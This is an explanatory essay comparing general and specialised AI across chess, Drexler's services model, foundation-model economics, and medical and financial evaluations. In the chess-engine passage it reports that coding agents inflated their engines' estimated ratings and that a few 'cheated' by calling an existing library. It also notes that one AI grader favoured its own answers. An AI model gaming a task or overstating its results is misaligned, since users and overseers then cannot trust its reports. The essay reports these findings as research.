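Some versions of this argument appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Their theorem concerns search, meaning any procedure that tries options one by one and looks at how good each is. It says that if we average over every possible problem of a given size, all search procedures that never repeat an option do equally well:

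$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, A) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, B)$$

Here A and B are two search procedures, f is a problem (a rule that gives each option a score), m is the number of options tried, and d is the list of their scores. The sum covers every possible f.

Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. Then it doesn't matter in what order someone opens the boxes. In four of the eight arrangements, they find their first prize in the first box they open. In two they find it in the second box, and in one they find it in the third. No rule for choosing the next box can improve on this, because the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others.

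Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always have the same contents. Someone who finds box 1 empty should skip box 2 and go to box 3. The order matters now, and a searcher who notices the pattern will do better than one who doesn't.

Real problems are like the second case. Similar chess positions tend to have similar values, and nearby parts of a photograph tend to have similar colours. Almost all the problems in the theorem's average have no such pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. A general learner can be good at every problem people care about and do worse only on problems that are pure noise. The theorem applies equally to narrow systems, since a specialised optimiser does no better than random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready later showed that the result doesn't hold for some kinds of self-play, where a program uses practice games to choose a champion.

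Narrow systems should also do well because a team that only cares about chess can use any method that a general AI project uses, and spend all its computing power on chess. With equal knowledge and effort, its program should be at least as good at chess. But if practice at other tasks makes a system better at chess, the team would have to train on those tasks too to keep up, and its system would become more general.

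In practice the effort is rarely equal. AI companies spend billions of dollars on general models, and no chess team has a budget close to that. A general model could therefore beat a specialised product that would have won if both had received equal effort, so the equal-effort claim is of little use for predicting which will be ahead at any given time.

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument on the other side. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on massive search. In Go, programs using self-play and search overtook those built on human knowledge about twenty years later. He saw a similar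 pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's lesson is about methods, though people sometimes read it as a claim about systems. Search and learning are general methods, but Deep Blue and AlphaZero's chess player used them only to play chess. The lesson gives makers of specialised products good reason to worry if their main advantage is hand-written expertise. It doesn't imply that a chatbot should outplay a chess engine, because the engine's makers can use search and learning too.

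### How well language models play

People tried ChatGPT at chess soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022. The Spectator recalls a "cascade of elementary blunders and illegal moves". In early tests, later chat models, including GPT-4o Mini, failed to win a single game against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. In late 2025, *LLM Chess* (2025) still used a random opponent to rank more than 50 models and tested only the best against an engine. By then the best had become respectable players. In September 2025, Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average player on chess.com.

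Language models have not always improved at chess as they improved at other tasks. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* rates gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, at about 1,800, while Magnus Carlsen rated o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, at about 1,200. These figures are rough and come from different sources, but o3 was much better than the older model at mathematics and programming. General ability can apparently rise a long way while skill at one task falls.

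Language models are also weak at chess puzzles. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains 100 new positions, each with a single best move. When Epoch published it in December 2025, all the leading models found fewer than 40% of those moves. Five human players each tried 20 of the positions, a sample slightly harder than the full set, and the two best got 75%.

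By October 2026 the leading models were much stronger. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against eight engines of different strengths and converted the results to ratings on the scale of Lichess, a chess website. They also built Queen, a model that joins a small language model to the neural network from Leela Chess Zero.

| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network, without search | 2,987 |
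| Stockfish, limited to 3,000 positions per move | 2,838 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Queen (small language model plus Leela's network) | 2,697 |
| Stockfish, limited to 1,000 positions per move | 2,597 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2,201 |
| Stockfish, limited to 100 positions per move | 2,085 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2,071 |

Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro would beat most amateurs. But judging by its rating, it would score only two or three points in 100 games against Stockfish limited to 3,000 positions per move, counting a draw as half a point. That is a heavy restriction, because Stockfish normally examines millions of positions per move. The gap between Gemini and unrestricted Stockfish must therefore be much larger than the one in the table, though it can't be calculated by subtracting these ratings from the CCRL figure of 3,653, which is on a different scale.

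Each model played only 32 games, so its rating could easily be wrong by 100 points or more. That makes the order of Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol uncertain, but the gap between them and the engines is far too large to be luck. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may play better.

Chess strongly supports the equal-effort claim. Leela's network has 240 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Queen has about 4 billion, and Bhaskar and colleagues put the leading general models at around a thousand times that size. A single game by GPT-5.6-Sol often cost more than $15, whereas Stockfish is free and runs on a phone.

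General models are weaker at chess mainly because of what their developers train them to do, not because of their basic design. DeepMind researchers trained a fairly small transformer, the same type of network that language models use, on ten million games annotated with Stockfish's evaluations. It reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 without looking ahead. A developer that cared enough about chess could probably close much of the gap.

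### Calling an engine, or writing one

A general AI that can use a computer can run one program to play chess and another to do accounts, just as a person can, so it doesn't need to be good at both tasks itself. In chess, it can send the position to Stockfish and play the move it returns. It would then be as strong as Stockfish, even if it would lose to a decent club player unaided.

Queen is a more elaborate combination, in which the language model can draw on what Leela's network computes about the board at every stage and writes an explanation along with its move. In each round of training, Bhaskar and colleagues had the model analyse the positions after its three most promising moves and combined those analyses into one explanation. They then used Stockfish to filter out bad results and trained the model on the rest. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1,782 to 2,697.

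Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) objects that most of the credit belongs to the engine, and notes that Leela's network is 290 points stronger on its own. The criticism is fair, but the headline is unfair because the 514 rating belongs to an early version that was trained without Leela's network and lost every game. That rating should be compared with the 1,782 of the early version that had the network, which is still an enormous difference. Anyone who only wants a good move is better off using the engine directly. The language model is useful because it can explain the move in English, though its explanations sometimes describe chess ideas that don't apply to the position.

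If no specialised engine were available, a general system could build a working one very cheaply. Not long ago, this would have taken a skilled programmer weeks. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to write chess engines without giving them any chess knowledge. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages. The best reached a rating of about 2,100, and a typical first version in a common language cost an estimated $2 to $30.

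These engines are still far weaker than Stockfish. The agents also overestimated their engines' ratings by 200 to 1,100 points because they ran too few test games and made them too short. They used those estimates to decide whether a change had helped and when to stop, so they often stopped too early. A few cheated by calling an existing chess library instead of writing the engine. Acher and Jézéquel rightly counted this as a failure, but using a library would have been sensible for someone who only wanted to win at chess.

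A general AI that is weak at a specialised task can therefore still do it well if a good tool exists and the AI can use it. But using the tool doesn't put the AI ahead of anyone else who has it. An AI that plays chess through Stockfish can at best match a person who does the same. To gain a lead in chess, the AI would have to build a better engine than Stockfish, which its rivals can get for free, and keep the new engine from them.

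## Drexler's AI services and the arrival of foundation models

A chatbot that gets its chess moves from Stockfish combines a general system with a specialised one. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, expected advanced AI to be a much larger combination of this kind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he argued that a growing collection of specialised systems could eventually do anything a general AI could do, and that progress could be very fast even if nobody built a single system that did everything.

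### A service that builds services

Drexler calls the members of this collection services. A service performs a task for a client, either a person or another program, and normally delivers a limited result in a limited time. Language translation is one of his main examples. An excellent translator would need to know a lot about history, law and chemistry, because documents mention them, but it would still only translate text. A service can therefore have very broad knowledge and a narrow job.

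*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler's slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, gives a short argument for generality. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks. AI automates tasks, so it will increasingly do the work that produces new AI, and one of the available services will be developing new services.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, but nobody sells a system that does this. One AI service could discuss the request with the staff, another prepare the records, a third train a model, and a fourth test it and watch for errors. Together, the services would gain a new ability without any of them becoming more general. Drexler calls the end point of this process Comprehensive AI Services. In his view, a comprehensive range of services takes the place of the general ability of a single AGI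 system.

The collection also needs a way to find the right service for each request. Drexler suggests describing both requests and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that similar tasks get similar vectors. A common measure of similarity is:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot k}{|q|\,|k|}$$

Here *q* describes the request and *k* describes what a service does. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A real system might use hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two, the first for law and the second for medicine. A question about a surgeon's negligence might be (0.8, 0.6), which scores 0.8 with a purely legal service at (1, 0) and 0.6 with a purely medical one at (0, 1). If no service scored well, the system could request a new one. For the negligence question, two services score well, but neither can answer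 it alone.

Drexler's model allows a kind of recursive self-improvement in which feedback across many services improves AI technology as a whole. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's picture of one AI rewriting itself, but Drexler saw no obvious limit to how fast the improvement could go, so his model is compatible with a takeoff that is just as fast.

Drexler's account also suggests that specialised systems would keep improving while a general one improved. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he predicted that developers would "pounce" on any more general learning technique and build it into a broader range of services. But they can only do this with techniques they know about. Drexler's report also treats automated research as compatible with strong centralisation, so a single company might own most of the services and could get far ahead of everyone else without combining them into a single general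 agent.

### Would one integrated agent do better?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with part of this forecast. Ngo thought services would probably be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. A system trained on court documents, for instance, might learn to imitate lawyers without understanding law as people do. But Ngo expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves.

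One reason is that many tasks are hard to divide between services. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. Ngo also objected that separate services would duplicate abilities they all need. A unified system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do wouldn't need retraining for each one, and it would be much closer to an AGI than to a service.

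Drexler anticipates some of this in his report. Organic chemistry has little to do with customer relations, and a chemical company employs different people for each. Someone has to coordinate them, but that job needs only a small part of what the specialists know. Drexler argues that a single network doing all this work would have to recreate the same divisions internally, where they would be harder to see.

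Drexler cites a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small networks called experts. For each fragment of a sentence, another component chose a few experts to process it. The experts all started with the same design but specialised in different features of language during training. This is good evidence that division of labour helps, even within what looks like a single task. It is weaker evidence for separate services, because the experts learned together inside one system and nobody decided in advance what each should do.

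Ngo's objection is compatible with that kind of modularity. The dispute is about whether people should choose the parts and be able to understand what passes between them. Ngo thought requiring this would be a serious handicap, because systems trained as a whole were already beating systems with separately designed parts. For example, translation programs once used separate stages to analyse grammar, choose words and order them, until neural networks that learned the whole conversion replaced them.

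A designed structure still helps when data and computing power are scarce, because the system has less to learn. As both become more plentiful, training the whole system together tends to work better, and developers move on to harder tasks that they must again divide up. If that pattern continues, the most ambitious AI systems at any time will resemble Drexler's collections of services, while single models will handle more and more of the older tasks.

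Drexler also thought there would be little practical reason to build an AGI agent, and that doing so would require conceptual breakthroughs that building services would not. But a collection of services needs something to decide which to use and how to combine them for an unfamiliar job. Ngo pointed out that this coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world. There would also be pressure to give it more authority. For example, a company would have little reason to keep a chief executive who could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice.

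This objection has held up well. Many of today's agents consist of a language model and a fairly simple program that lets the model make a plan, call a tool, read the result and choose its next step. Once developers had capable language models, connecting them to tools did not take another major breakthrough. Drexler had accepted that there was "no bright line" between services and agents, and that services would make AGI easier to build, but the step from services to agents now seems smaller than his report implied.

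An agent gains little advantage from services that everyone else can use too, as with Stockfish in chess. The exception would be an agent that can do the services' work internally in a way that outside developers couldn't match.

### Train once, adapt many times

Drexler doubted that one system could generalise across the full range of human knowledge, and wrote that it was hard to imagine what this would mean. A month after his report, OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model that could produce rough summaries and translations without separate training for either. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler admits that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general such models could become.

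GPT-2's successors changed how developers usually build specialised systems. A developer can adapt a foundation model that has already learned language, common facts and some reasoning, instead of training a system from scratch.

The easiest way to do this is prompting, which means describing the task in the model's input, perhaps with a few examples. This takes minutes and doesn't change the model itself, but the model has to process the instructions again every time.

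Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as several thousand customer questions with good answers. The training adjusts the model's parameters to make similar answers more likely. A common shortcut called low-rank adaptation leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is a square table of parameters inside the model, the adapted version is:

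$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *B* could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as *W*, but the developer trains only the 65,536 numbers in *B* and *A*, about 0.4% as many as in *W*. A company can keep one copy of the foundation model and store a separate small correction for each job.

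In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs. Suppose a large model assigns a blurred photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat, a 29% chance of showing a lynx and almost no chance of showing a lorry. The small model can learn more from these probabilities than from the label "cat", because they also show which mistakes are reasonable. With language models, the developer may have only the large model's written answers, but these can still be very useful. The small model is much cheaper to run and may do almost as well on the chosen task, though it usually lacks some of the large model's breadth.

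Distillation also makes a lead harder to keep. Anyone who can buy a model's answers can train another model on them, though AI companies generally forbid customers from using the answers to build a competing model. A company that keeps its best model for internal use avoids this risk but gives up the income from selling access.

### One large cost shared by many tasks

In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's model needed an update because it left out this shared first step. Once a capable model costs a great deal to train, repeating most of that work for each task is extremely wasteful. Readers of Drexler's report could easily imagine developers training a separate model for every task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation would spread gradually through the economy.

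Barnett illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that building a system for one task costs $1 trillion, while building a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. For *n* tasks, the total cost in billions of dollars is 1,000*n* with separate systems and 999 + *n* with the general model.

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
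| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

The first task costs the same in both worlds, but the second costs $1 trillion in one and $1 billion in the other. Someone who looked only at the first task would see no difference between the two worlds.

The effect on timing is just as large. If developers spend $100 billion a year, they automate their first task after ten years with either approach. After another ten years, they have automated a total of two tasks with separate systems, or 1,001 with a shared model. A shared model also makes it worthwhile to automate small tasks. If a job is worth $5 billion, many companies would pay $1 billion to automate it, but nobody would pay $1 trillion.

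In this example, specialised AI improves because general AI has improved. For ten years neither has much effect on the economy, and then many specialised systems arrive at around the same time. General AI is ahead only until it has been adapted to specific tasks, which could take a few weeks for a task that needs a little fine-tuning. This resembles the lumpy progress that Hanson thought unlikely. It doesn't fit a general system leaping ahead while narrow ones stand still, or a steady advance in which narrow systems come first.

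General AI could spread suddenly across many tasks without giving one company a sudden lead. If the general model's owner rents it out, everyone can adapt it cheaply, but if the owner keeps it private, everyone else still faces the original cost. Barnett expected only a few firms to be able to afford the best foundation models. He thought a firm that trained its model with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have almost no share of the market.

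Developers can weaken that concentration by releasing a model's parameters for anyone to download. FutureHouse, a research organisation, made its chemistry model ether0 by further training a general model that the French company Mistral had released. FutureHouse didn't have to pay for the general training, but it depended on Mistral to pay for it and be willing to share the result.

### Generality grows by degrees

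In Barnett's example, developers get nothing useful until they have spent the full $999 billion. Real general models have been useful well before that point. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general still. Companies built products on these models without waiting for one that could do everything. Each new model makes a smaller group of tasks practical than in Barnett's example, and income from those tasks helps pay for the next model.

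How sudden the change looks therefore depends on how far apart the useful stages are. Barnett guessed that a model able to automate almost everything people do would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training compute as one able to automate a few valuable tasks. At the pace of the 2010s, when training compute doubled about every six months, that increase would take about eight to seventeen years. Better training methods would shorten that time, while shortages of chips or electricity would lengthen it. At the low end of the range, Barnett expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, which concerns how abruptly economic growth speeds up, but still didn't expect it to look much like foom.

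Adaptation also takes more work for some tasks than others. A model that already writes good English needs little adaptation to answer routine letters, but far more to control a robot arm or predict the result of a laboratory experiment, because the developer may have to collect new measurements. The tasks that arrive in a bunch would mainly be those that resemble what the model has already learned, and others would arrive later.

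### When small specialised models pay

A general model is usually more expensive to run than a smaller one built for a single task. Barnett expected this to keep specialised AI common, though more so in some jobs than in others. An AI chief executive would benefit from being as general as possible, because almost any kind of knowledge might affect its decisions. A translation service could use a much smaller model and still be good enough for most customers.

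In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler makes a stronger case for small models based on the cost of training. The computing power needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, *N*, multiplied by the amount of text it reads, *D*. Developers who want the best result for a given budget increase both together, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size:

$$C \propto N \times D \propto N^2$$

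A model with 50 billion parameters takes about a hundredth as much computing power to train as one with 500 billion. The budget for the large model could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion parameters, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together the small models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one, respectively, and each would produce roughly that many times as much output per dollar.

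The calculation leaves out the training text. Each of the 100 medium-sized models is trained on a tenth as much text as the large one, so together they use ten times as much. There may not be enough good material on all 100 subjects to give each model different text, and if much of the text is the same, the developers are paying 100 times to teach basic grammar and arithmetic. Fine-tuning a shared model avoids most of that duplication, but it makes the specialists depend on a general model again.

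Drexler acknowledges that specialising a model takes more than computing power. Somebody has to choose the training data, judge the answers and recognise where the model fails. The people who can do this for heart disease or materials science mostly work in hospitals and universities, while the people who know how to train models work in AI companies. Those companies have often found it easier to spend more money on a general model than to organise hundreds of collaborations. Drexler expects AI assistants to remove much of this obstacle by guiding doctors and scientists through the work.

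In this later version of the services model, a large general model has the specialised role of understanding the request, keeping track of the context and directing smaller models and other tools. Drexler's example is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model coordinates 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity".

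Biomni looks a lot like the collection of AI services Drexler described in 2019. But the general model plays a larger role than his argument suggested, because it selects what to use and interprets the results. Improving the language model can therefore improve the whole system, while a better database helps only with questions that need it. Systems like this make specialised tools likely to survive, but they don't make general models less important.

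Prices give companies a reason to use small models where they can. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 per million tokens of output, where a token is a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. GPT-5 mini cost $2 and GPT-5 nano cost $0.40. All three were general models, so small models are not necessarily specialised. A company could cut the price it paid for output by 96% by switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5 nano, without building its own model.

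Suppose nano is too unreliable for a company's customer service, but fine-tuning a similarly cheap model would fix the problem for $50,000. Counting only output tokens, the company saves $9.60 per million compared with the full model, so it recovers the $50,000 after about 5.2 billion tokens, or a little over ten million answers at 500 tokens each. A large bank might send that many in a few months, but a small business never would, so renting the full model would be cheaper for it.

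The calculation also changes with every new model release. If next year's small general model can do the job without fine-tuning, the company may not recover its investment. Running costs still matter for top-end models, though, as the price of GPT-5.6-Sol's chess games shows. Specialised products are safest where they are far cheaper for the same quality, or where they use data that developers of general models cannot get.

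## Medicine and finance: general models against products built for one profession

Doctors and investors can use a general chatbot or a product made for their profession. In medicine, the best-known specialized products include OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which is part of a long-established reference service. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports OpenEvidence's estimate that 40% of physicians use its product.

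Both products use retrieval-augmented generation. When a doctor asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, the software searches medical papers and guidelines and passes the most relevant parts to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Because OpenEvidence and ChatGPT both rely on language models, a contest between them compares two ways of adapting general AI to a profession. A contest between Stockfish and ChatGPT is different because Stockfish is a chess engine with no language model.

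### The Nature Medicine study

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) compared the two products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The team, from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, used 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. HealthBench awards points for meeting physician-approved criteria, such as telling a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care. The general models did better than both products on both tests.

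The team had found the same thing with older models in a December 2025 preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The journal's reviewers thought that version was unfair to the clinical products. OpenAI had made the HealthBench test, the model that graded the answers, and one of the top-scoring models. Both tests were public, so the general models might have seen the questions during training. The team had also typed questions into the clinical products' web pages but used APIs for the general models, and hidden instructions and length limits can differ between the two.

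In response, the team replaced the single grader with a panel of three general models and added a test with human graders. They collected 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's secure version of GPT. Twelve physicians, who didn't know which system had written each answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three physicians rating each answer. The team also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results.

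| System | Average physician rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products. This is much better evidence than the benchmark scores, because the questions were new and no AI company took part in the grading. The gaps were fairly small, though, and the team found no significant difference in how often the systems produced harmful or invented content.

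Google's AI Overview is not a medical product, yet it scored about the same as the clinical products, so the physicians may have been marking down short summaries of search results, whatever the product's speciality. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If the overall rating weights the four qualities equally, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so presentation probably accounts for part of its deficit. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that an overall ranking would favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

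One reviewer still had doubts about the revised study. The three models on the grading panel were also the three general models under test, and the study did not compare cost, speed or citation quality, though citations are a large part of what the clinical products offer. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 of OpenEvidence's references and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the references supported its answers. In a later comment in Nature Medicine, Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati argued that the limited benchmarks restrict what anyone can conclude from the comparison of general models with clinical products.

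OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying that the authors had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published the study after being refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the study's small sample. The team had published its scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set of 100.

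### The evaluation that OpenEvidence won

Later in June, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. The study used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week. A group of 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions from their own specialties and chose the better one or called them equal. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search on.

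The main score was the win difference:

$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and equally accurate in the rest. Its win difference is therefore about 30 percentage points. The next table gives each system's average win difference against the other three, based on physicians who saw the answers without citations.

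| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

Answer length affected these scores, because physicians tended to prefer longer answers and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter. Physicians often preferred its answers only slightly, and its lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points when Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians called "much better".

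OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors worked for the company, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The team published the questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers can check them. The low response rate is harder to correct for. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. Just over half of the respondents already had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also preferred it on accuracy, by 22.6 points.

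The typical comparison took about two minutes, which is long enough to read two answers but rarely to check them against the literature. The accuracy scores therefore partly measure how accurate an answer seems to a specialist.

### Why the two studies disagree

Each study took its real questions from users of the kind of system that won. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses with OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, each kind of system could be better at the questions its own users ask.

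This can't be the whole explanation, because the studies' results also differed on HealthBench. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points. The general models had won in the Nature Medicine study, where AI models graded the answers.

AI graders' bias towards general models seems unlikely to explain the reversal on its own. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, but the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. Scoring an answer against fixed criteria can also give a different result from comparing two answers directly, and the studies used different versions of most of the systems.

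Other tests don't settle whether general or medical systems are better. One of the journal's reviewers pointed to NOHARM, a safety benchmark on which a medical system very narrowly beat the best general one. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 questions in Chinese. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese model for medicine, earned 56.3% of the available points. OpenEvidence came second with 44.9%, barely ahead of the general model Kimi-K3 with 44.6%.

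OpenEvidence's rank depended heavily on the task. It came first at finding the problem in a complete laboratory report, but seventh at answering a clear question about a short case. Most of the supporting evidence came from Chinese guidelines, which may have helped the Chinese models. On simple questions about what a guideline recommends, all ten systems scored at least 97.5%, so a product can no longer stand out much by knowing the guidelines.

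Neither the general models nor the clinical products have a secure lead. None of these studies measured whether patients did better. A hospital choosing a system would learn more from testing several on its own doctors' questions than from any of these rankings.

### Training a model for the profession

A company can also train a model on medicine instead of adding a search system to a general one. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 general and medical models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities. It adds new cases every week, so a model can be tested on cases newer than its training data. Each case has about six scoring criteria, drawn from a verified physician's advice. An answer gains points for correct advice and loses points for errors such as recommending antibiotics for a virus.

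GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, while the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%. Google's MedGemma 27B, a much smaller medical model, scored 5.9%. Baichuan M3 beat several well-known general models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%, so Yan and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that general models "consistently outperform" medical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading, which may have helped OpenAI's other models. GPT-4.1's scores for whole cases also agreed only moderately with those of physicians.

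The results show that medical training can't make up for a much weaker starting model. It can even make a model worse, because the model may lose general skills while it learns medical ones.

Yan and colleagues also tested how much retrieval helps by giving six models medical reference material to consult on cases from January 2026. Qwen3-14B, a small general model, improved from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2 improved only from 36.8% to 37.2%. If this is typical, retrieval alone will improve answers less and less as general models get better. A product like OpenEvidence would then depend more on its sources, its layout and how well its answers match what doctors want.

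The best-known attempt to train a language model for finance had a similar problem. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month.

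Researchers from Queen's University in Canada and the bank JPMorgan soon compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT. GPT-4 did better on most of the tasks both had been tested on, although nobody had adapted it to finance. On ConvFinQA, a set of linked questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%.

GPT-4 almost certainly cost far more to train than Bloomberg's model, so this was not a comparison at equal spending. Nearly half of Bloomberg's training text was general rather than financial, and OpenAI was training on the same kind of text at a larger scale. Much of the financial text came from the web, where other developers could find similar material. Bloomberg had paid to build its own general foundation, but OpenAI was already selling access to a better one when Bloomberg announced its model.

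### Bridgewater's private judgement

Three years later, the hedge fund Bridgewater started from a general model that another company had trained, working with Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026) describes how they fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to sort documents for investors.

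In one of the six tasks, the model had to decide whether a news article would matter to a senior investor. An article about share prices falling after Donald Trump threatened China with tariffs counted, but one about his claim to Greenland did not. Other tasks included recognising whether a central bank document pointed to a change in interest rates, and finding where the standard wording at the end of an email began. Bridgewater's investors decided the correct answers.

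With a simple description of each task, leading general models got only about half of the answers right. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions, explaining, for instance, that a small company's first sale of shares is relevant to finance but uninteresting to an investor who follows whole economies. These instructions raised the models' accuracy to the mid-70s. The best model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%.

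Fine-tuning needed examples with reliable answers. Bridgewater first bought labels from people without investment expertise, but many were wrong. The team trained a model on these labels and then tested it on the same documents. Wherever the model's answer differed from the label, either the label was wrong or the case was hard, so an expert reviewed it. This let the experts correct the data without reading every document.

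The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning. It produces several answers, and each answer *i* gets a score:

$$r_i = \text{reward}_i - \beta\,\overline{(\log p_{\text{student}} - \log p_{\text{teacher}})}$$

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

The first part of the score is a reward that depends on whether the answer is right. The second is a penalty for moving too far from a "teacher", an earlier version of the same model. The penalty is based on the average difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to each piece of the answer, and β sets its size. Training then makes an answer more likely if its score is above the average (*A* is positive) and less likely if it is below. For example, if one of four answers is right, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no penalty, then the average is 0.25. *A* is therefore +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25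 for each wrong one.

Every 20 training steps, the current model replaced the teacher if it had beaten the previous best score on separate test documents. The team also alternated between tasks instead of mixing them within each batch, and changed the rule that limits how strongly a single answer can affect the model.

| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B before fine-tuning | 44.8% |
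| Qwen3-235B after standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Best general model with the best instructions | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B after the full training method | 84.7% |

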